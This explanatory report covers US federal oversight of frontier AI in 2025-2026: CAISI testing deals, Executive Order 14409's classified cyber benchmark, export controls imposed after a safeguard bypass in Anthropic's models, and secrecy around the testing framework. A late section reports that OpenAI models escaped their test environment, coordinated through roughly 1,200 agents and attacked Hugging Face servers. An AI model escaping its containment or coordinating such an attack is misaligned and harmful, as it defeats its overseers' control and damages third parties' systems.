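In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommended that NIST and other agencies prioritize recruiting AI experts, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. AI companies could release models that CAISI had never seen. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation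 therefore overstated CAISI's role when it compared the plan's evaluations to approvals by the Food and Drug Administration, which drug companies need before they can sell a new drug.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had already renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

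Developers frequently supplied CAISI with versions of their models that had weaker safeguards or none. Section 4.2 never clearly required companies to report results from such versions. NIST's announcement includes no results from any of the evaluations. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

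### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the administration's next steps to that announcement. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 60 days to set up the following process:

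1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks, and set a threshold. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed it. The order calls these "covered frontier models."
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
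4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The fourth step depends on timing because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers and defenders alike. If a power company and the makers of its software get the model a few weeks before everyone else, they can find and repair flaws before criminals can use the same model to find them. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs, and the White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE.

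The order provides for government access up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners. Many descriptions instead say that the government gets 30 days before the public release. If a company plans to give its model to partners on September 1 and to the public on September 15, full participation would give the government access from August 2, but access from August 30 would also meet the order's terms. An earlier plan had contemplated a 90-day review, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses.

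If the benchmark's tasks became public, developers could train models on them and inflate the scores, and adversaries might learn which attacks the government fears most. But keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for a company to know whether its model is covered. Under Biden's order, a developer could calculate its training compute and compare it with a published number. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* pointed out that the 2026 order could replace such thresholds with a measure of capability. A developer cannot run a classified benchmark on its own, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

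Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service noted that the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer stayed out, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the danger. It also warned that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

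### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced two frontier models off the market, Anthropic's newly released Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes public reports that, after the release, an American company warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Users who bypassed the safeguards could use the models' full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

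On June 12 Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a specific company needs a license for exports that the general rules would otherwise allow. The letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

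Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a lawsuit the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in September (Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A senior official later gave Fox Business a reason, saying that Anthropic had lost the government's trust by responding recklessly to the problems with its release and being unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

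Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered the use of both novel:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
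- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the position that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models that way.
- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign persons from every country.

Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and were not required to.

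Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). But the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

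The researchers who got around the safeguards had done a red team's work. Their finding had a much larger effect than any result known to have reached the government under section 4.2, although officials learned of it through a private company's call rather than a testing program.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but it said it had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand and was limiting the release at their request. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It said it did not believe government access of this kind should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

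The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that on July 8 the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model broadly the next day, 13 days after the limited release. No law is known to have required OpenAI to wait. It complied two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its own market, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what a company would do if it felt free to refuse.

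### The framework nobody outside may read

The administration had until August 1 to design the voluntary process. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials discussed it in Washington with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document discussed at that meeting a draft and could not determine whether it was finished.

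Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving, The Daily Signal reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). An official gave Axios another explanation, which Protect Democracy quotes in its complaint: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw no good reason to hide how the program works. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling." In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the framework to be published. The signers included Common Cause and the Center for American Progress, but also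 Americans for Prosperity, which had campaigned against Biden's reporting rule.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but refused to produce the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration's October 30 letter came with an index of 30 withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes.

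| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The index is outsiders' best evidence of how the process works. The government was already clearing partners in June, before it had a framework, and was still clearing them seven weeks after it finished a short one. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so developers apparently proposed customers and officials approved them. The government cited the draft executive order as the program's legal authority but withheld the draft as privileged.

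The government withheld the framework partly under the Freedom of Information Act's first exemption, for national security, which covers only properly classified information. That conflicts with what officials had said in August, when the official quoted by Axios implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or only part of it may be classified. In either case, companies had already discussed it at a meeting with officials.

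In the fall, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had a copy, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The last question matters for testing because the British institute and its US counterpart jointly tested two American models in 2024. The Daily Signal reported in August that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models, whose weights anyone can download. A staged release would work differently for open models because developers cannot control who uses the weights once they are public.

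### Whether "voluntary" was the right word

Some critics argued that the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a de facto involuntary regime on June 26, before GPT-5.6 was widely available. The Center for American Progress, usually far from the foundation politically, made the same argument in more detail. It accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly feared that a president could use secret, unreviewed power over releases to reward friends and punish opponents. For example, officials could approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other.

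The Center for American Progress also called the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer. But the disclaimer, Section 3(c), says only that "this section" does not authorize licensing, and the order's general provisions preserve agencies' powers under other laws. Lutnick used the export statute, so he did not violate the order. Still, a developer reading the disclaimer in early June would have been badly misled about what could happen to its next model.

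Just Security pointed out that the administration could not impose mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the order invoked none. It expected courts to quickly block any attempt. Export controls gave the administration a statute to cite, whether or not it applies. They also worked faster than a court could act. Anthropic disabled its models the same day, and the controls ended within three weeks.

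A license normally comes with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, but the 2026 system had none of these in public view. A company could lawfully release a model without showing it to anyone, but the Commerce Department might then send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The framework was voluntary in law, but that term understates the pressure on companies. The pressure could change with the administration's attitude, because it rests on one use of export controls that no longer applies and on a threat to use them again.

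In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo's office asked Lutnick about the legal basis. Senator Mark Warner proposed mandatory NSA review, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). His bill would give the government more formal power than the order does, but Congress would write the rules and companies could read them.

### Comparison with the 2023 reporting duty

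The table compares section 4.2 of Biden's order with the two kinds of testing that followed it.

| | Section 4.2 | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The developer | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Which dangers | Biological weapons, software exploits, influence on events, self-replication | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
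| What triggers it | 10^26 operations in training | The developer's agreement | A score on a classified benchmark, if the developer takes part |
| Who sees the results | The government, in confidence | The government and the developer | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| What the government can do with them | Ask more questions and inspect records | Suggest improvements | Help choose who gets the model early |

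Government testing removes the main weakness of section 4.2, which was that it depended on the tests a developer chose to run. Federal testers can look for dangers the developer ignored and run the same test on several companies' models. They also see a covered model before its release, which BIS's quarterly schedule did not guarantee. These gains still depend on the developer's consent and how much time it allows for testing.

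The 2026 order covers a narrower range of dangers. A model could give expert help with a pathogen and still fall below the threshold if its hacking ability is mediocre. CAISI might catch such a model, but the order does not name CAISI. The lead agencies must consult its parent, NIST, along with other bodies. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

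The order's threshold and 30-day window might not help with a danger that arises while a company is still testing a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests escaped their testing environment and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated on a message board and some 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that researchers trying to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether testing under the federal framework covers this kind of behavior. Section 4.2 might not have revealed the behavior either, though it did cover planned training and the security of work in progress.

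Both systems kept test results from the public. But under Biden's order, anyone could read the threshold, what the reports would cover and the proposed deadlines, and could object to them in public comments. Chaudhry and others were able to comment because BIS published its draft. In 2026 the government kept the rules secret too, so outside experts could not point out flaws in them.

Under section 4.2, a developer risked punishment for hiding results but not for bad ones. The 2026 order lets a developer decline to show the government anything, but officials have shown that they will use export controls to take a model away from its users if they learn by any route that it has a dangerous capability. Companies therefore have reason both to cooperate early and to be careful about what they tell the government.

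### State disclosure laws

State law now requires some of the public disclosure that neither federal system provided. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. From January 1, 2027, it requires developers to publish a similar framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both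 laws leave the choice of tests largely to the developer, as section 4.2 did. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, but overriding a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.
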